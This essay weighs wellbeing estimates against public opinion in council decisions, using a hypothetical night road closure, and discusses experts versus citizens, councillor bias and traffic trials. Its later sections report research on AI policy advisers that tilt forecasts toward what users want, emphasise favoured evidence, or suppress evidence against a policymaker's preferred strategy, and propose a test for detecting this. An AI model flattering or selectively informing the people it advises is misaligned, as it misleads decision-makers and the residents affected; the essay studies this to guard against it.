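Even after residents have chosen the adviser's aims, the wellbeing estimate and the poll will sometimes support different options, and the council will have to decide how much weight to give each. The weights can't be the same for every policy, because some residents may oppose the night closure now but would welcome it once they had tried it, while others know exactly what it would do and still don't want it.

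### When experts should lead and when citizens should

*Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of making wellbeing policy. Under the "social planner perspective", experts pick a measure such as life satisfaction and rank policies by their estimated effect on it. Under the "citizen perspective", the people affected work as equals with academics and the staff who deliver services to define wellbeing, choose how to measure it and judge the options.

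Each group knows things the others don't. In one exercise with people in financial hardship, staff from the charity Turn2us warned that long questionnaires discourage people in crisis from seeking help. One participant questioned life-satisfaction scores because she had once thought the domestic abuse she experienced was normal and nothing to be dissatisfied about.

Fabian and colleagues treat the citizen perspective as the default and give three criteria for choosing between the two.

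| Criterion | Experts should lead when | Citizens should lead when |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | One person's choices barely affect other people | Choices spill over, so individual and collective interests conflict |
| Proportionality | The decision is too minor to justify a slow, costly process | The decision has serious consequences or is ethically fraught |
| Scale | The policy is national, such as defence or official statistics | The policy is local, such as aged care or public amenities |

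Their example of a decision important enough to justify the cost is Ireland's repeal of its constitutional ban on abortion, which followed citizens' assemblies. They think it made sense for experts to run early experiments, such as New Zealand's first wellbeing budget, because that got the experiments started. They also don't regard scale as a permanent barrier, since a national wellbeing index could grow out of many local ones.

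The night closure is a local matter that would help some residents sleep but disrupt others' drive home, so citizens should probably lead. This doesn't require simply following the 60%. Fabian and colleagues describe a process with a broad survey, a working group, a workshop for other interested parties and a second survey. Residents in the working group might decide that the wellbeing measure should include feeling safe on the street, and some might change their minds about the road.

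The criteria can also conflict. Air pollution crosses every boundary, which favors letting citizens lead, but controlling it takes national rules, which favors experts. Fabian and colleagues offer no rule for such cases. Their criteria also leave out why the estimate and the poll disagree, which greatly affects what the council should do.

### What should shift the weight

It is easiest to defer to experts when people disagree only about means. If everyone wants quieter nights but disagrees about whether closing a road or resurfacing it would work better, the analysts' estimate should count for most, because they have better evidence about effects. No measurement can settle whether quiet matters more than access. However, estimates of what works usually depend on a view of what matters. For example, if an analyst used life satisfaction to judge a domestic violence service, a woman who thought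 her abuse was normal might appear not to need it.

The cause of the disagreement should also matter. If residents have mispredicted the effect, the estimate deserves more weight. If they have other aims or are worried about the nurses, their preference deserves more. If the score omits something, the adviser should correct it before weighing the two. But an expert can claim that anyone who disagrees has mispredicted. Fabian and colleagues criticise psychologists who suggested that cigarette taxes make smokers happier but did not propose asking the smokers. Later studies of those taxes have produced conflicting results.

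Better evidence should generally get more weight. Many people believed that "scared straight" programmes reduced crime among delinquent teenagers, until a randomised trial found that they increased it. Fabian and colleagues cite this as a success for expert evaluation, and a council with a trial like that could reasonably overrule popular belief about what works. Weak evidence of severe harm is an exception. A rough estimate that a new junction will kill two children a year should get more attention than a precise estimate that it will raise everybody's satisfaction by 0.01 points.

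When a few people bear most of the effect, the council should give their losses and views more weight than a simple poll does. Housing is the hardest case for this rule. In many rich countries, well-organised local groups block new homes. The homes do affect these groups, but they would affect their future tenants more, and those tenants don't live there yet. Fabian and colleagues reply that locals would be only one party to the discussion and that it would often change their views, as similar methods did with opposition to waste sites in Canada. This reply works only if someone in the discussion represents the future tenants.

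A council can also take more risks with a scheme it can undo. If the wellbeing estimate is promising but residents oppose the scheme in a poll, a trial lets them judge it from experience, and a failed trial lasts months rather than decades. But some of its effects may be permanent. A nurse who gives up night shifts because of the detour may not get them back when the road reopens.

Sometimes rights or the law already settle the question. If the closure would unlawfully cut off a disabled resident, neither the WELLBYs nor the 60% can justify it. Fabian and colleagues object that the wellbeing planner recognises no such limits and values even freedom only because it makes people happy. But citizens can help reopen a question that the law has settled, as they did with Ireland's constitutional position on abortion. So an adviser should state what the law requires and, separately, whether people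 want to change it.

Official rules can set in advance how much weight to give measured wellbeing and what the public says it wants. A draft of the Department for Transport's *Implementing low traffic neighbourhoods*, on English schemes that restrict through traffic, said that "local support is paramount". Under a rule like that, a good estimate of a scheme's effect on sleep would justify trying to persuade residents but not overruling them.

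### Why one fixed weight fails

A council might prefer to skip all this and give each signal a fixed weight, say 50% each. There is a standard way to combine two estimates of the same quantity, which gives more weight to the more precise one:

combined estimate = (x/s² + y/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

Suppose the adviser estimates that the closure will raise life satisfaction by 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.02. Residents predict that it will lower their own satisfaction by an average of 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.04. If each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, the adviser's gets 80% of the weight and the residents' gets 20%, so the combined estimate is a gain of 0.034 points.

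If a better study halved the adviser's standard error to 0.01, the residents' share would fall to about 6%. That is sensible if the residents were predicting how they would feel, but absurd if they were voting on what should happen to their road, because a better study of sleep doesn't reduce anybody's right to vote. Averaging therefore makes sense when both signals are evidence of the same thing, but not when one of them has authority.

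Even with two pieces of evidence, the formula assumes that each is right on average and that their errors are unrelated. If a rumour has convinced everyone in the city that the detour takes 40 minutes, polling more people will make the wrong answer look more precise. If residents have already read the adviser's estimate, their answers partly repeat it, so the average counts it twice.

A more basic problem is that a formula that uses only the 0.05 points and the 60% must give the same advice whenever those two numbers are the same, regardless of what produced them.

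### Three diagnoses of the night closure

Suppose first that residents mispredict the effect of the closure. They think the detour takes 40 minutes when it takes six, and most say they would accept six. The adviser should recommend that the council publish the real time, try the closure, and then ask residents again. The wellbeing estimate gets more weight here, but only enough to justify testing the closure, not imposing it. If 60% still object after driving the detour for several months, misprediction probably wasn't the reason for their objection.

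Now suppose residents know the detour takes six minutes and accept the sleep forecast, but value being able to use the road at any hour more than the quiet. They have made no mistake that a trial could correct, and although a trial might soften their opposition through habit alone, that wouldn't prove them wrong. The adviser should recommend against the closure and use the wellbeing estimates to rank the options that keep the road open, such as a quieter surface or a lower speed limit.

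The third possibility is that the benefits fall on a minority. Say the city has 20,000 affected residents. The 4,000 beside the road would gain 0.4 points each, 12,000 drivers would lose 0.05 each, and the other 4,000 would notice nothing. The gains total 1,600 points and the losses 600, so the average gain is still 0.05. If every driver objects, the opposition is also still 60%, but the poll now mostly measures how many people drive.

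In this case the adviser should report each group separately and look for a way to protect the neighbours with less harm to the drivers. A minority of drivers may lose much more than the average of 0.05. If 1,000 of them work nights and lose 0.4 points each, they account for 400 of the 600 points lost. Giving them permits would remove two-thirds of the drivers' losses, though their cars would bring back some of the noise. The elected council should then decide because, unlike a referendum on one closure, it can also consider other roads on which the same neighbours have lost.

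Real opponents would probably have a mixture of reasons. The adviser could recommend a short follow-up survey asking them how long they expect the detour to take, whether they would still object if it took six minutes, and whether permits for night workers would change their answer. If opposition fell from 60% by 25 percentage points when people learned the real time, and by another 15 when the council offered permits, only 20% would still oppose the closure. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, so the council should treat that 20% as a reason to run a trial, not as a substitute for the trial's result.

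### Four forms of advice

Once it has a diagnosis, the adviser still has to present its advice in some form, and each form leaves somebody with a cost.

| Advice | Cost to the council | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend by wellbeing | Has to defend an aim that voters may not share | May lose something they value without a say |
| Recommend by preference | Has little defence if the results are bad | Live with harms that most people misjudge or don't suffer |
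| Report both and explain the gap | Needs more time and takes the blame for choosing | Depend on councillors to read the evidence fairly |
| Propose a trial, then a vote | Pays for monitoring and may have to reverse the scheme | Live under the rule before they have a say |

A single recommendation is the quickest to read, and it works well when nobody disputes the aim. For a disputed policy, there is a strong case for reporting both measured wellbeing and what the public says it wants, because this leaves the judgment to politicians, whom voters can remove. But there is good evidence that politicians misread figures they dislike.

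Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish city councillors simple, invented data about public services. In one table, 47 of 56 parents were satisfied with one school and 107 of 139 with another. The first school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, although the second had more satisfied parents. When the labels were "A" and "B", about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly. Other councillors saw the labels "public" and "private", or judged similar figures about road maintenance. Between 84% and 98% chose correctly when the answer best suited their views on privatisation, but only 38% to 61% did when it most contradicted them.

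Giving councillors more evidence didn't reduce their bias. In another experiment, they saw one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider had done better, councillors' existing views influenced their answers more with five rows than with one. Ordinary Danes showed much the same bias. An adviser that explains the gap between wellbeing and preference in a long annex may just give councillors more material to misread.

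Requiring councillors to give reasons may not fix this. Christensen and Moynihan (2024) found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information. Written reasons are still worth having, because opponents and journalists can check them, but the council shouldn't expect them to make the first reading any fairer. The Danish experiment suggests an easier precaution. The adviser could label the closure, the new surface and the lorry ban as options A, B and C, and let councillors compare the results before they learn which is which. Some would guess, but councillors would read the figures at least once with less partisan bias.

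A trial followed by a vote depends less on how councillors read a table. English councils already have the legal power to run trials through experimental traffic orders. According to Gloucestershire County Council, an order can last up to 18 months, and the council can change most of the restrictions during the first six. Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Experimental Traffic Regulation Orders* explains that the orders are meant to let residents and businesses experience new rules before they comment.

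The drawback is that people have to live with the scheme first. Hackney Council's *Active traffic orders* notes that a council doesn't have to consult before making an experimental order, and that the public can object only during a six-month period while the order is in force. So the nurse would be driving the detour before she could formally object to it. Objections aren't a vote, so a council that wanted a vote would have to add one. It should fix the question, the date and the list of voters before the trial starts. In the votes on Stockholm's congestion charge, the city and its suburbs gave different answers, so a council that drew up the list after seeing the results could decide the outcome.

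The night closure lapses after 18 months unless the council decides to keep it, which gives opponents some protection. The trial won't settle everything, because the council would have to judge it on noise, sleep and journey times rather than life satisfaction. It is still the best of the four options if misprediction could plausibly explain the gap between measured wellbeing and what the public says it wants. Otherwise, reporting both is better, though Boston's school timetable came with neither a trial nor a report of both.

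### Advice that suits the person asking

All four forms assume that the adviser gives the same analysis to anyone who asks. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model what happens if it doesn't. In their model, an AI knows more than the user about some relevant fact and is designed to value both accuracy and how well off the user feels. This gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

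A user who expects an adviser to tilt its forecasts toward what she wants can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but she still learns less than she would from a neutral adviser. As a simplified illustration, suppose a neutral adviser would forecast a gain of 0.06 points from a good road closure and 0 from a useless one. A mayor wants to keep the road open, so her adviser takes 0.02 off both forecasts. If she knows this, she can add the 0.02 back. But if the adviser instead forecasts 0.02 for the good closure and 0.01 for the useless one, ordinary error could hide the difference, and knowing about the tilt won't recover the lost information. Users who don't expect any tilt do worse, because they mistake the adviser's agreement for information and become more extreme in their views.

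In the model, the distortion in the AI's advice is milder when people's beliefs match what they want, as committed partisans' do, and does the most damage when the two differ. They differ for a mayor who thinks the closure would probably help residents but hopes it wouldn't, because drivers decide elections. *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (Egorov, 2026) adds that people torn in this way are probably the most likely to consult an AI.

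The model is theoretical and concerns an individual seeking political advice, not a leader with a staff. The direct evidence so far shows a small effect. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a preliminary audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election just before the midterms. With memory of past chats switched on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.1 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. An AI policy adviser could likewise report both measured wellbeing and public preferences accurately, yet favour one by emphasising it.

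Other experiments give conflicting results on how much harm a sycophantic model does. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. An ordinary chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic, and people who got unbiased examples found the rule five times as often. By contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised and improved their accuracy on objective tasks, apparently because it raised points they had neglected. Only 6 of 249 experts had predicted that sycophancy would increase polarisation but that using the AI would still reduce it overall. So a mayor may learn more from a sycophantic adviser than from none, but she would learn more still from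 a neutral one.

### Choosing the signal after the decision

A leader who has already decided can cite whichever of the two signals supports her decision, even if the model advising her doesn't flatter her. The mayor can justify the closure by citing the wellbeing estimate and calling opponents misinformed, or reject it by citing the 60% who oppose it and saying she is following the public's wishes. Fact-checking won't catch this because both figures are accurate.

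The more measures an adviser reports, the easier it is for the mayor to find one that supports her choice. Suppose the adviser reports life satisfaction, sleep, a poll, a predicted preference and a count of consultation responses, and each is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others. At least one will support the mayor's choice 97% of the time. Real measures tend to agree with each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a council that lets its mayor choose among five measures after seeing the results hardly constrains her.

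The adviser could also make the choice for her. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that an AI could detect which strategy a policymaker prefers and suppress the evidence against it, so that the result looks objective. A leader may also be able to change public opinion before it is polled. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models political elites who decide how far to reshape public opinion when they need majority support, and argues that AI makes this much cheaper and more precise. If the mayor's office has spent the spring persuading residents with chatbots, a poll in June is weak evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

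The best protection is for the council to record, before the adviser produces any figures, which dispute it thinks it is facing, which signal should take priority and what result would change its mind. The mayor could still depart from the record, but she would have to do so in public. This would work better for routine decisions than for emergencies, when nobody has time to agree a rule first.

Egorov and Sonin's model also suggests a way to test the adviser when nobody knows the true answer. The tester varies what the user claims to want and what the user claims to believe, one at a time, and compares the advice. Council staff could pose as a mayor who wants the road closure and as one who doesn't, and in each role ask once saying they expect it to work and once saying they expect it to fail. If the adviser forecasts better sleep for residents when the mayor wants the closure than when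 the mayor doesn't, it is fitting its forecast to the mayor's wishes.

How much of this protection the council needs depends on who receives the advice. If a mayor reads it alone, nobody else can notice what the adviser played down. In the model, better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice, which is a good reason to keep human analysts who can form their own view before reading the advice. Officials may also learn from past failures. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports that members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, but that 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed no such pattern.

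An elected council has an advantage over a lone mayor because its members' biases differ. The councillor who hopes the closure fails will look hardest for errors in the sleep forecast, and the one who hopes it succeeds will do the same with the poll. They can make these checks only if both receive the full analysis at the same time as the mayor. Residents also need the full analysis, including the options the adviser rejected.
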